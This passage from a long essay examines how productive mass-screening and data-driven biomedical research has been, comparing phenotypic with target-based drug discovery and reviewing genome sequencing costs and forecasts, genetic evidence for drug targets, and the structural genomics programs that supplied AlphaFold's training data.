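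Other companies had similar results. Vallance reports that Pfizer ran 62 screens on enzymes or whole bacteria and got four leads (6.5%). AstraZeneca ran 65 campaigns, and *ESKAPEing the labyrinth of antibacterial discovery* (Tommasi, Brown and colleagues, 2015) identifies getting compounds into bacteria as a major scientific challenge. These failures make it unlikely that GSK's results were due simply to running its screens badly.

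Testing compounds on live bacteria, called phenotypic screening, removes one source of error because every hit must already be able to reach something the bacteria need to survive, but such screens can still fail to produce a lead. *48,015 → 0* (Bradford, 2024) describes a screen by GARDP, a nonprofit that develops antibiotics, against highly resistant strains of two species. GARDP tested 48,015 compounds, most of them chosen using rules that predict which molecules can enter such bacteria and stay there. It confirmed two hits, neither good enough to be a lead. Bradford comments that it is reasonably easy to find compounds that kill bacteria but very hard to find drug-like ones. Even so, phenotypic screening is the main source of new antibacterial compounds, according to GARDP's summary of a talk by Merck scientist Carl Balibar.

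### Which approach found more drugs?

Outside antibiotics, researchers still disagree about whether the move to purified targets was a mistake. The debate intensified after *How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) traced the origins of first-in-class drugs, which work in a new way. Eder and colleagues at Novartis repeated the analysis in 2014 over a longer period. *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years. *Where Do Recent Small Molecule Clinical Development Candidates Come From?* (Brown and Boström, 2018) looked at compounds chosen for human trials rather than at approved drugs. In the table below, small molecules are ordinary chemical drugs, as opposed to biologics, which are antibodies and other proteins.

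| Analysis | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony | First-in-class small molecules approved in the US, 1999–2008 | 28 from phenotypic screening, 17 from target-based |
| Eder and colleagues | All first-in-class drugs approved in the US, 1999–2013 | 78 of 113 from target-based work |
| Sadri | All small-molecule drugs | 9.4% from target-based assays |
| Brown and Boström | 66 clinical candidates published in one journal | 43% from known compounds, 29% from random high-throughput screening |

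Much of the difference between the two counts of first-in-class drugs comes from biologics. Swinney and Anthony put their 25 biologics in a separate category, while Eder and colleagues counted theirs as target-based because developers of biologics usually start from a known protein. Counting Swinney and Anthony's biologics the same way would raise their target-based total from 17 to 42, against 28, which is enough to reverse their result. Without biologics, the target-based lead in Eder and colleagues' count narrows to 45 drugs to 32.

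The analyses also define phenotypic screening differently. Swinney and Anthony used the term for nearly any discovery made without a target in mind. Eder and colleagues reserved it for testing large numbers of compounds, mostly chosen at random, for an effect on a living system. They created a separate category, chemocentric discovery, for projects that began with a compound already known to be active. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, is one of Swinney and Anthony's 28 phenotypic drugs. The chemists who developed it started from cytisine, a plant compound whose nicotine-like effects had been known since 1912. Nitisinone, a treatment for a rare metabolic disease, came from a family of herbicides.

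On the narrower definition, only two of the 28 drugs, the immunosuppressant sirolimus and daptomycin, still count as products of phenotypic screening. Five of the others, including the antipsychotic aripiprazole, are missing from Eder and colleagues' list. Eder and colleagues included only drugs with a new target or pathway, while Swinney and Anthony also accepted drugs that act on an old target in a new way. The figure of 28 is therefore poor evidence for large phenotypic screens, since it mostly reflects older kinds of discovery, in which researchers followed up a known compound or noticed an unexpected effect. Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022) favor the phenotypic approach, but they also say in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* that many of its historical successes came from animals, patients or luck instead of screens on cells.

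The choice of years matters because drugs take so long to develop. Eder and colleagues found a median of 22 years between the first publication of the underlying idea or type of compound and approval. Nearly all the drugs in their sample that weren't target-based originated before 1985, when companies were only beginning to clone targets. An analysis that ends in 2008 may therefore include the last drugs from the older approach and few from the newer one. Swinney and Anthony considered such a lag but saw no strong sign of it in their data. In the longer series, target-based drugs outnumbered the others in most years after 2003, but there was no statistically significant trend. A lag seems likely, but these counts are too small to confirm it.

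Sadri's much lower figure comes largely from counting every small-molecule drug, including those found decades before researchers could test compounds on a cloned human protein, so it is a poor measure of how well the approach has worked since the 1980s. Sadri's review also found that even the drugs from target-based projects often work partly through proteins other than the intended target, according to a summary by Technology Networks, a science news site. A project can therefore succeed even though its original hypothesis was incomplete.

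None of these analyses counts failures. Comparing the productivity of the two approaches would require knowing how many projects used each and how much they cost. Many of the 28 phenotypic drugs came from earlier decades, so spending during this period is the wrong basis for comparing them with the 17 target-based drugs. Swinney and Anthony note that the industry concentrated on target-based work in these years, but that doesn't show that the 17 drugs were a poor return.

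The results also vary by disease. Of the 28 drugs that Swinney and Anthony attribute to phenotypic screening, 14 treat infections or disorders of the nervous system, where target-based screening produced only four. In all other areas combined, phenotypic screening produced 14 drugs and target-based screening produced 13. This makes sense because researchers can easily see whether a microbe stops growing, but often don't know which protein to target in a brain disorder.

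Target-based screening did much better with follower drugs, which act in the same way as an existing medicine. Swinney and Anthony credit it with 83 of the 164 followers approved in the period they studied, compared with 30 for phenotypic methods. By the time a company makes a follower, an earlier drug has already shown that acting on the target helps patients, so the screen only has to find another molecule that does the same thing.

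### Drugs that began as screening hits

The success of high-throughput screening has to be judged separately from that of target-based discovery, since a team with a target can also start from a known compound. Of the 45 target-based small molecules in Eder and colleagues' data, 18 began with a high-throughput screen and another 18 with compounds related to known ones. The 18 from screening make up 23% of the 77 small molecules assigned to either approach. Adding the seven small molecules from phenotypic screens raises the share to 32%, although some of those screens tested only a modest number of natural extracts. Brown and Boström's figure for clinical candidates, 29%, lies between these two figures. The two samples differ in kind and period, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that large screens have supplied about a quarter to a third of new small-molecule drugs and candidates.

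That contribution is substantial and includes several important drugs. Pfizer's maraviroc, which blocks a receptor that HIV uses to enter immune cells, began as a hit in a screen against that receptor. Swinney and Anthony classify GSK's eltrombopag, which raises the number of platelets in the blood, as a target-based discovery.

Screens on cells have also led to important drugs. Vincent and colleagues describe a screen that used cells carrying part of the hepatitis C virus to look for compounds that stop it from copying itself. This led to daclatasvir, which acts on a viral protein with no known enzymatic activity, so an ordinary enzyme assay could not have found it. Combinations that include drugs of this type now clear the virus in over 90% of patients. Other cell screens led to risdiplam, the first oral drug to slow spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling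 muscles, and to the cystic fibrosis drugs ivacaftor, tezacaftor and elexacaftor. A combination of those three, approved in 2019, is suitable for about 90% of people with cystic fibrosis.

The cystic fibrosis drugs show that the line between target-based and phenotypic discovery can be blurred. Researchers already knew which gene causes the disease and screened cells carrying versions of it, but they didn't specify how a compound should correct the fault. Vincent and colleagues count ivacaftor, one of these drugs, as a phenotypic success, while Eder and colleagues don't include it among the eight drugs they classify as phenotypic. Drug companies now often combine the two approaches, and some, such as Recursion, run automated screens that photograph cells.

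A successful screen supplies only a starting point. Brown and Boström found that more than half of the clinical candidates were structurally very different from the compounds their projects had started with. On average, chemists had added 85 daltons, roughly the weight of six carbon atoms with their hydrogens. Existing drugs are already fit to give to people, so screening them for new uses might avoid this work. The Toronto laboratory assembled its collection partly for this purpose, and found that colchicine, an old gout medicine, inhibited thyroid cancer cells. But as of 2022, Vincent and colleagues knew of no approved new use that had come from a planned screen of such a collection. The well-known cases, such as sildenafil (Viagra), came from effects that doctors happened to notice in patients.

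## Genome sequencing and its medical results

A target-based screen needs a good target, and in the 1990s many researchers expected the human genome to supply thousands. A genome is an organism's complete DNA, and sequencing it means working out the order of its bases, the four chemical units abbreviated A, C, G and T. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases, and the Human Genome Project, an international program that ran from 1990 to 2003, aimed to read them all. A laboratory can now sequence a person's genome for less than a hundred-thousandth of the cost of the first.

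### From one fragment at a time to billions

Standard sequencing machines can't read a human chromosome from one end to the other. Laboratories break the DNA into pieces, read each piece, and use a computer to work out how the pieces fit together, according to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute.

The Human Genome Project read its DNA fragments with a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s. The laboratory makes many partial copies of one fragment. Each copy stops growing at a random position, when it picks up a modified base that carries one of four dyes, depending on the base. A machine then sorts the copies by length in a thin tube. The color of the shortest copy identifies the first base, the color of the next shortest identifies the second, and so on for several hundred bases. Each tube handles one fragment at a time, so centers had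 to run more tubes to get more sequence.

The machines that NHGRI's centers adopted in 2008 read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. In the most common design, the fragments stick to a glass surface and an enzyme copies each one into a small cluster. In each cycle, the machine supplies dyed bases, each cluster takes up exactly one, and a camera records the color of every cluster. After 150 cycles the machine has read 150 bases from every fragment, whether the surface holds a million fragments or several billion. Split-and-mix chemistry is efficient for the same reason, since each step acts on many compounds at once.

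Single reads contain errors, so laboratories usually read each position about 30 times on average. For 3 billion positions, this takes 90 billion bases of raw sequence, or 600 million reads of 150 bases. Software then aligns the reads with the reference genome from the Human Genome Project and lists the differences.

### The cost of a human genome

NHGRI puts the cost of the first human genome sequence at between $500 million and $1 billion. That includes about $300 million for the draft of June 2000 and $150 million for refining it by 2003. The better-known figure of $2.7 billion is total US spending on the project, which also paid for work on other species and for new technology. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the institute's later figures:

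| Date | Cost per human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million |
| January 2006 | $12.6 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $343,000 |
| October 2011 | $7,700 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

Between October 2007 and October 2011, as sequencing centers changed methods, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 920-fold, halving roughly every five months. Over the next ten and a half years it fell only about 14-fold.

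In October 2026 the machine maker Ultima Genomics (2026) announced an upgrade that it says makes a $60 genome possible. Patients and consumers pay more. Human Longevity (2026), a health company, began selling a clinical-grade genome for $599 in August. The two figures aren't comparable, because a retail price also covers handling the sample, interpreting the result and making a profit. Even NHGRI's figures leave out lining up the reads and identifying the variants. Still, laboratories are benefiting from the lower costs. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center's *Ultima UG100 WGS* describes sequencing about 900 human samples in 2025 for the price of a genotyping array, a chip that checks only a preselected set of variants. Sequencing is also faster. The draft genome took 15 months to sequence, while a Roche machine that the Spanish center CNAG (2026) installed in September can analyze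 a genome in four hours.

### The forecasts and what came of them

Sturdy (2025) recalls in *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* that US President Bill Clinton greeted the draft human genome in June 2000 by saying that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases." British Prime Minister Tony Blair expected its implications to surpass those of antibiotics. According to WORLD's *Humbled science*, Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced the public project, saw "at least the potential to reduce the number of cancer deaths to zero" within the lifetimes of people then living.

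In 2000 Francis Collins, who led the US public effort, predicted "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian made more specific predictions for 2010 and 2020 in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, an article adapted from a 2001 journal paper. A genome project newsletter in the archive of Oak Ridge National Laboratory forecast a sixfold increase in the number of drugs.

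The table below compares the main forecasts with the results. Many of the results come from *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (Joyner and Paneth, 2019), a critical review of Collins's predictions. The count of predictive tests is Collins's own from 2010, as reported in *Evidence-Based Genetic Education of Non-Genetic-Expert Physicians*.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Collins, 1999: in 2010 a young smoker learns that his genes raise his risk of lung cancer sixfold, and quits | By 2019 nobody had found a gene with that large an effect. A review of 18 studies did not find that telling people their genetic risk changes their behavior |
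| Collins and colleagues, 2001: researchers begin to find genes for some of the most common illnesses within five to seven years | Correct, but most of the variants had small effects |
| Collins and colleagues, 2001: predictive tests for many common conditions by 2010 | Tests for about a dozen conditions |
| Collins and colleagues, 2001: genetic tests of drug response are standard for many drugs by 2020 | Tests help to avoid some rare, serious reactions, but trials showed little benefit for most common classes of drugs |
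| Collins and colleagues, 2001: gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness reach the market by 2020 | Genome-wide studies had supplied few drug targets by 2019 |
| Collins and colleagues, 2001: by 2020 every tumor has a molecular fingerprint that determines its treatment | Only a small fraction of patients had tumors with a clear target for a drug |
| Project newsletter, about 2000: from about 500 drugs to at least 3,000 by 2020 | This required about 125 new drugs a year. Newman and Cragg's count for 1981 to 2019 averages 49 |

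Several reassessments appeared on the tenth anniversary of the draft. Wade (2010) wrote in the *New York Times* article *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in the search for the roots of common disease. Scientific American noted that sequencing had become surprisingly fast, but that progress on personalized treatment had been disappointing. The news service HealthDay reported that Collins had reviewed his slides of predictions for 2010 and found that most had come true. But he conceded that the genome had probably not yet directly affected most people's medical care, and said that "most of the revolution lies ahead in the next 10 to 20 years." In 2021 Denny and Collins published new expectations in *Precision Medicine in 2030*.

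In 2010 it was too early to judge the effect on new drugs. Writing almost a decade later, Joyner and Paneth argue that the founding assumptions of precision medicine, the tailoring of prevention and treatment to a person's genes, are unsound. Family history, neighborhood or body weight often predicts disease at least as well as thousands of gene variants. Trials that used genetic tests to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin found no benefit, while a single pill with the same ingredients for everyone helped prevent heart disease. Joyner and Paneth find no effect of the genome project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health, and would prefer to spend research money on problems such as obesity and opioid addiction.

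The original promise covered most human diseases, so it's reasonable to look for an effect on life expectancy across the whole population. But a cure for a rare disease hardly changes life expectancy, so the criticism is stronger for common diseases than for rare ones.

### Why common diseases were harder than expected

Many geneticists had assumed that a modest number of common variants explained most of the inherited risk of common diseases. Collins and colleagues wrote that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to contribute to diabetes.

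The main tool for finding variants linked to disease was the genome-wide association study, which checks hundreds of thousands or millions of variants in people with and without a disease and picks out those more frequent in the patients. Suppose a variant makes up 30% of the copies at its position in healthy people and 33% in patients. The odds ratio, which measures the strength of the association, is (0.33 ÷ 0.67) / (0.30 ÷ 0.70), or about 1.15. If 10% of people without the variant get the disease, one copy raises a person's risk to about 11.3%, too small a change to guide medical care.

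Detecting an effect this weak requires many people. With a million variants to test, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50,000 false positives, so researchers normally require a p-value below 5 in 100 million. In this example, a study would need about 7,000 patients and 7,000 controls for an even chance of reaching that threshold. If the difference in frequency were half as large, the study would need about four times as many people. Cheaper testing therefore helps researchers find more variants, but those found later tend to have smaller effects.

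Sturdy describes the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British project that searched for genetic variants behind seven common diseases and in 2007 reported 24 regions of the genome with strong evidence of an association. The effects were modest, and the consortium saw little prospect of using them to predict disease. Researchers then wondered whether rarer variants might have larger effects. The UK10K project, launched in 2010 to look for them, reported five years later that there were few "quick wins" to find. Some researchers now add up many small effects into a polygenic risk score, but Sturdy says the prevailing view is that such scores currently have little medical value.

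Association studies have linked far more genes to disease than expected. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) reports 862 for type 2 diabetes.

An association also doesn't show which gene is responsible or what that gene does. People inherit neighboring variants together in blocks, so dozens of variants may show the same association although only one matters. Most of these variants lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, which make up about 1.5% of the genome. Such a variant may raise or lower the activity of a gene, which is not necessarily the nearest one. Minikel and colleagues report that existing gene-mapping scores identified a likely gene at only 27% of the regions from one of the largest diabetes studies.

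### Successes and how long they took

Researchers found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, before the Human Genome Project began, by following the disease through affected families. The first drug to correct the faulty protein, ivacaftor, arrived in 2012 and helped only the small share of patients with certain mutations. In January 2019, Joyner and Paneth dismissed the cystic fibrosis drugs as expensive and only modestly effective. That judgment was soon out of date, because the three-drug combination that suits most patients came later that year, 30 years after the gene was found.

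Research on the gene PCSK9 led to a drug in less time. In 2003 French researchers traced very high cholesterol in a few families to mutations in this gene. Others soon found that people born with a broken copy have low cholesterol, less heart disease and no obvious ill effects, which suggested that a drug could safely block the gene's protein. Regulators approved the first two such drugs in 2015. Joyner and Paneth point out that the clue came from rare families, not a large association study. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review of genetic methods, calls this success an outlier.

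Neither discovery needed cheap genomes, but cheap genomes have directly helped doctors diagnose rare diseases. Doctors once had to guess which gene to test, and can now order a test of all of them at once. Omics! Omics!'s *ASHG Notebook* (2026), a blog report from a genetics conference, describes a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands that sequences about 5,000 genomes a year, mostly for rare diseases. The group expects to reach 10,000 next year without buying new machines. Its leader, Alexander Hoischen, argues that one sequencing method can replace many of the laboratory's older technologies. A diagnosis can end years of uncertainty for a family, but Joyner and Paneth note that it has seldom led to a treatment. They add that laboratories have often had to reclassify variants they first thought harmful.

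Sequencing has had mixed results in cancer. In 2002 British researchers sequencing genes in tumors found that many melanomas carry a mutation in a gene called BRAF. Vemurafenib, which blocks the mutant protein, won US approval in 2011. But sequencing a patient's tumor helps only if a drug works against the mutation it reveals. In one randomized trial, patients whose doctors used tumor sequencing to choose drugs did no better than those on conventional treatment. Joyner and Paneth also saw no benefit in the early results of a much larger US program that had screened 6,000 patients. They think this is because few tumors have a usable target and because tumors, which contain several populations of cells, can adapt.

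Prenatal testing is the clearest example of how higher throughput can improve a medical test. Fragments of DNA from the placenta circulate in a pregnant woman's blood. Chromosome 21 normally supplies about 1.3% of all the DNA fragments in her blood. If the fetus has the third copy of the chromosome that causes Down syndrome, and placental DNA makes up 10% of the total, that share rises by about a twentieth. A laboratory that reads 10,000 fragments expects 130 from chromosome 21, and the six or seven extra ones can't be distinguished from random variation of about 11. With 10 million fragments it expects 130,000, and the 6,500 extra ones are 18 times the random variation. Researchers demonstrated the method in 2008, as sequencing costs fell sharply, and US laboratories were selling the test by 2011.

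Pathogen sequencing has produced medical results even faster. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first volunteer received a vaccine based on it in March. Laboratories then sequenced millions of samples to track changes in the virus, and scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant this way in November 2021.

Prenatal tests and surveillance came into use within a few years because the sequence alone provides most of the information they need, whereas developing a new drug requires much more.

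### Genetic evidence and the choice of target

Large genetic studies may help drug companies choose targets even when they can't usefully predict who will fall ill. Genetic evidence comes from people, rather than from dishes or mice. Someone who inherits a less active version of a protein has, in effect, taken a weak drug against it since birth. A variant's small effect needn't count against the target. Common variants near HMGCR, the gene for the protein that statins block, change cholesterol only slightly, but statins lower it a great deal because they block much more of the protein.

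Minikel and colleagues tested this idea on the industry's record. From a commercial database of drug programs added since 2000, they took 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease. They then collected 81,939 links between genes and traits from family studies, association studies and other sources. A drug program had genetic support if the gene for its target had a link to the same disease or a very similar trait, which was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%. For programs that had entered human trials, they calculated:

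relative success = (share of supported programs that reached the market) ÷ (share of unsupported programs that did)

Drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as drugs without it. This advantage was usually largest in Phases II and III, where drugs have to show that they work. The ratio exceeded 2 in 11 of 17 disease areas and was 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene. It also rose with confidence that the right gene had been identified. Neither the size of the genetic effect nor the year of discovery made a significant difference, so the weaker associations from later and larger studies appear to be as useful as the early ones.

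In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (2019), King, Davis and Degner of the drug company AbbVie had already tested a similar claim, a 2015 estimate by Nelson and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2024 study. Using newer data, King and colleagues found that genetic evidence more than doubled the rate of approval when the responsible gene was clear. They also checked whether the evidence predicted later successes, and for single-gene diseases it did.

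That check matters because the main comparison is retrospective. Researchers discovered most of the genetic support in Minikel and colleagues' data after the drug programs had begun, so few companies had used it to choose their targets. A successful drug might also prompt geneticists to study its target, which would create genetic support later. *Human genetics as a model for target validation*, a review of diabetes research, considers this unlikely to explain the whole effect, since Nelson and colleagues found a ratio of 1.8 for association studies alone, which scan the genome without favoring known targets. The 2024 analysis also does not account for whether a drug should raise or lower a protein's activity to treat a disease, which a company must know before designing one.

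The ratio doesn't mean that most disease genes make good targets. In type 2 diabetes, 4 of 19 genes that cause single-gene forms of the disease are targets of marketed drugs. Of the 645 genes that association studies have added since 2020, only two (0.3%) are. The rate for protein-coding genes picked at random is lower, about 0.06%, but a company that started from the list of 645 would still face a great many failures.

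Still, this is the best evidence that mass data can improve the choice of target. Jack Scannell, co-author of *When Quality Beats Quantity*, doubts much of what geneticists have promised. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he complains of "genetic triumphalism," but even he accepts that a target with human genetic evidence is more likely to be right than some others.

If genetic support causes the difference, it would raise the chance that a drug entering human trials wins approval from the usual 10% to roughly 25%. The effect on the industry has been much smaller because few programs have such support. When Minikel and colleagues collected their data, it was present in 4.8% of programs in trials and 4.2% of those that companies had abandoned. At 4.8%, a 2.6-fold advantage raises the overall success rate by only about 8%. Companies had taken just 1.1% of the possible gene-disease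 pairs with genetic support into trials. Many of the rest may be impractical, but most of the evidence is also recent. Programs that started from a genetic discovery took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial and 21 years to reach approval. At that pace, drugs based on the discoveries of the 2010s would mostly arrive in the 2030s.

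## Large-scale determination of protein structures

A gene's sequence gives the order of the amino acids in a protein but not the shape the chain folds into. Drug designers want the shape because many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in their target. Science (2008) cites HIV protease, an enzyme whose structure led to the first protease inhibitors against AIDS. From the late 1990s, as genome projects revealed thousands of unstudied proteins, governments and charities began funding structural genomics, the determination of protein structures in bulk. BioCentury's *Structural genomics* reported that structure-based drug design had lost favor to high-throughput screening because determining a structure took two years and cost more than $100,000, and that the new programs promised to revive the approach.

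### From gene to structure

Most structural genomics centers relied on X-ray crystallography. The laboratory clones the gene into bacteria or other cells, which make the protein, then purifies the protein and tries hundreds of solutions in search of one in which it crystallizes. A crystal holds a vast number of copies of the molecule in a regular array. When X-rays pass through it, the scattered waves reinforce one another in certain directions and form a pattern of spots on a detector. The density of electrons at a point r, which shows where the atoms are, is

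ρ(r) = (1/V) Σₕ |Fₕ| cos(2π h·r − φₕ)

Here V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, each h stands for one spot, |Fₕ| is the amplitude of the wave that produced it, and φₕ is the wave's phase, meaning how far its peaks are shifted relative to the others. The brightness of a spot gives the amplitude, but the detector doesn't record the phase. Researchers now usually work out the phases by starting from the known structure of a related protein, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026), an economic study of structural biology. For a protein unlike any known one, they need extra measurements, for instance on crystals in which selenium replaces some of the sulfur. Software then fits a model of the atoms to the density.

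In the early 1990s, seven researchers at Yale took more than two years to determine the structure of GroEL, a large protein that helps other proteins fold. By 2008 one of them, Andrzej Joachimiak, headed a center that solved about 180 structures a year, and he told Science that GroEL would now take about two months. Robots at such centers made and purified many proteins in parallel, set up the crystallization trials, photographed the results and tested the crystals in the X-ray beam. These centers had to speed up a chain of operations, whereas genome centers had mainly needed to speed up one, reading DNA.

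Proteins drop out at every stage of the process. The table below tracks the proteins that one large US center worked on between July 2005 and September 2007.

| Stage | Proteins | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning attempted | 3,849 | |
| Gene cloned | 3,492 | 91% |
| Protein produced | 2,832 | 81% |
| Protein soluble | 2,206 | 78% |
| Protein purified | 1,230 | 56% |
| Crystal grown | 418 | 34% |
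| Usable X-ray data | 228 | 55% |
| Structure solved | 166 | 73% |

Only 4.3% of the proteins yielded a structure, though some were probably still in progress. An earlier analysis of many centers, *The structural genomics experimental pipeline* (2004), put the chance of passing each of four steps (cloning, production, purification and crystallization) at about 45%, which would leave 4% of proteins with a crystal. The center in the table did much better at cloning and production, but two-thirds of its purified proteins didn't crystallize. If it had cloned genes faster, most of the extra proteins it purified would have failed to crystallize too. If it had solved another 5% of its purified proteins, it would have produced over a third more structures.

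Another way to use robots is to make more versions of the same protein. At Oxford, the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) typically made 9 to 20 shortened versions of each human protein in parallel, since cutting off a floppy end can help a protein crystallize. *High throughput production of human proteins for crystallization* (2010) reports that this produced purified samples of 48% of the proteins and structures for about 40% of those, or 19% overall. This success rate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the consortium chose different proteins. But the result resembles that of combinatorial chemists, who also did better with variants of a promising starting point than with many unrelated candidates.

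### The Protein Structure Initiative

The largest US program was the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), which the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) launched in 2000. It planned to solve only some proteins experimentally and use their structures as templates for computer models of related proteins, known as homology models. This works because two proteins that share more than 30% of their amino acid sequence almost always have the same overall fold. PSI centers therefore sorted proteins into families and looked for families with no known structure. In early 2005 the Pfam database listed 7,677 families, of which 36% had a known structure.

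The program had three phases, which Michalska and Joachimiak (2021), in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, describe:

| Phase | Work | Total structures by the end |
|---|---|---|
| PSI-1, 2000–2005 | Nine pilot centers build and automate the process | Over 1,100 |
| PSI-2, 2005–2010 | Four large centers mass-produce structures; smaller ones work on difficult proteins and methods | Over 4,800 |
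| PSI:Biology, 2010–2015 | Centers work with biologists on proteins of known importance | 7,000 to 9,400 |

Sources disagree on how many structures the program determined. Michalska and Joachimiak give more than 9,400, while the closing notice of the program's database, the PSI Structural Biology Knowledgebase, gives nearly 7,000. The lower figure seems more likely, because the PSI-funded centers in Michalska and Joachimiak's list of the largest centers account for only about 6,900. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* puts the budget at about $70 million a year. Over 15 years, that is roughly $1 billion, or $150,000 per structure, including the development of new technology.

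Chandonia and Brenner, who both worked at one of the pilot centers, compared the centers with ordinary laboratories in *The Impact of Structural Genomics* (2006). In the table below, a superfamily is a group of distantly related families.

| Cost of | PSI centers, 2000 to January 2005 | Ordinary laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Any structure | $211,000 | $250,000–300,000 |
| First structure in a Pfam family | $1.0 million | $1.5–5.5 million |
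| New fold or superfamily | $2.2 million | $2.0–7.3 million |

Costs fell as the centers gained experience. In the last year of the study, a structure cost $138,000 on average, and $67,000 at Joachimiak's center in the Midwest. However, the PSI's proteins were smaller than those ordinary laboratories studied. Adjusted for size, the last year's average was 66–85% of the cost at ordinary laboratories, which came from an official estimate with an unpublished method. The best traditional groups were also very efficient. Thomas Steitz's laboratory, which worked on huge assemblies such as the ribosome, spent about $166,000 per structure but only $14,000 per different protein chain.

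About 16% of the protein domains (separately folding units) that the PSI centers solved had a new fold or belonged to a new superfamily, compared with 4% for ordinary laboratories. In 2000, Brenner and a colleague had predicted that such centers might reach about 40%. At four of the nine centers, more than half the structures were of proteins at least 30% identical in sequence to one whose structure was already known. Koonin (2010), in *New variants of known folds*, wrote that researchers now rarely discovered new folds, and that most of the new ones were rare in nature.

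### Medical targets and Protein 3000

The SGC, a public–private partnership with laboratories in Toronto, Oxford and Stockholm, concentrated on human proteins of possible medical importance. The Scientist's *Big numbers, new tools at Keystone* reported an average cost of $125,000 for its first 180 or so structures, so choosing proteins for their relevance didn't make the work conspicuously expensive. The consortium has since solved the structures of over 2,000 proteins and, according to SGC's *Structure Gallery*, is the largest contributor of experimental structures for human proteins. Since 2010 its structures have mainly supported work on chemical probes, small molecules that researchers use to find out what a protein does.

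Japan's Protein 3000 project was more like the PSI. It aimed for 3,000 structures in five years and produced 3,199. Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of structural genomics*, credit it with structures for 1,192 distinct families, compared with 597 for the PSI, but the PSI count stops in January 2005, before that program's most productive years. Protein 3000 was then the most expensive life-science project the Japanese government had funded. Many of its proteins had no known function, and it drew much the same criticism as the PSI.

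### The dispute over value

Petsko (2007), a crystallographer at Brandeis University, argued in *An idea whose time has gone* that a structure is valuable only as part of an effort to understand what a protein does. He pointed out that homology models are often too inaccurate for drug design and that even an experimental structure may show the wrong state of the protein. When Novartis developed the leukemia drug Gleevec, the only available structure of its target showed the open form, but the drug binds the closed form. Petsko estimated that the Protein Structure Initiative's $60 million a year could pay for 100 to 200 ordinary research grants.

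An outside panel that NIGMS had asked to assess the program reached a similar verdict in December 2007. Science reported that the panel found the large centers "not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research." The panel also objected that sequencing was revealing new protein families faster than the centers could solve them. Gaetano Montelione, who worked on the PSI, replied that most of the new families were tiny and that the program was targeting the large ones. But the panel disagreed with Petsko, who had said the PSI had produced few widely used methods. It called the technology development "highly successful" and said that ordinary laboratories could adopt much of it.

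Citation counts partly supported the critics. Chandonia and Brenner compared 104 structural genomics structures deposited in 2001 and 2002 with 104 from other laboratories. By late 2005, the structural genomics structures had a median of 4 citations and the others 11.5. A third of the structural genomics structures had no published paper, compared with six of the 104 others. The centers had automated the experiments, but people still had to interpret each structure.

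Some obscure structures turned out to be useful. In 2008 researchers in Japan found that mice without a protein called Zc3h12a developed severe immune disease, but they didn't know what the protein did. Standley and colleagues describe how a computer search found a weak match to a protein from structural genomics whose function was also unknown. The matching amino acids formed a cluster typical of enzymes that cut RNA, and experiments confirmed that Zc3h12a is one. A laboratory that chose proteins for their known importance would probably not have studied the matching protein.

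NIGMS partly accommodated the critics with PSI:Biology, then announced in September 2013 that it would wind the program down. Its advisory council had concluded that the PSI was successful but had run its course. Money was a large part of the reason. NIGMS's parent agency, the National Institutes of Health, had lost 5% of its budget that year and was rejecting more than 80% of competitive grant applications. Jon Lorsch, the new director of NIGMS, also preferred to fund research that scientists proposed themselves. Steven Almo, who led one of the centers, told Scientific American that the program was ending just as its biological phase was becoming productive.

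### The data behind AlphaFold

All these programs deposited their structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive that crystallographers founded in 1971. In November 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed in a blind test that its AlphaFold2 system could predict many structures with nearly experimental accuracy. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for over 200 million proteins. EMBL's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe* quotes John Jumper, who led the work, as saying that public data were "essential" to it.

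AlphaFold2 starts from a protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A neural network uses such patterns to predict the protein's coordinates. DeepMind trained it on experimental structures, which Mohnen and Gans put at about 170,000, and on some of its own confident predictions. The system therefore depended on decades of cheap DNA sequencing as well as on crystallography.

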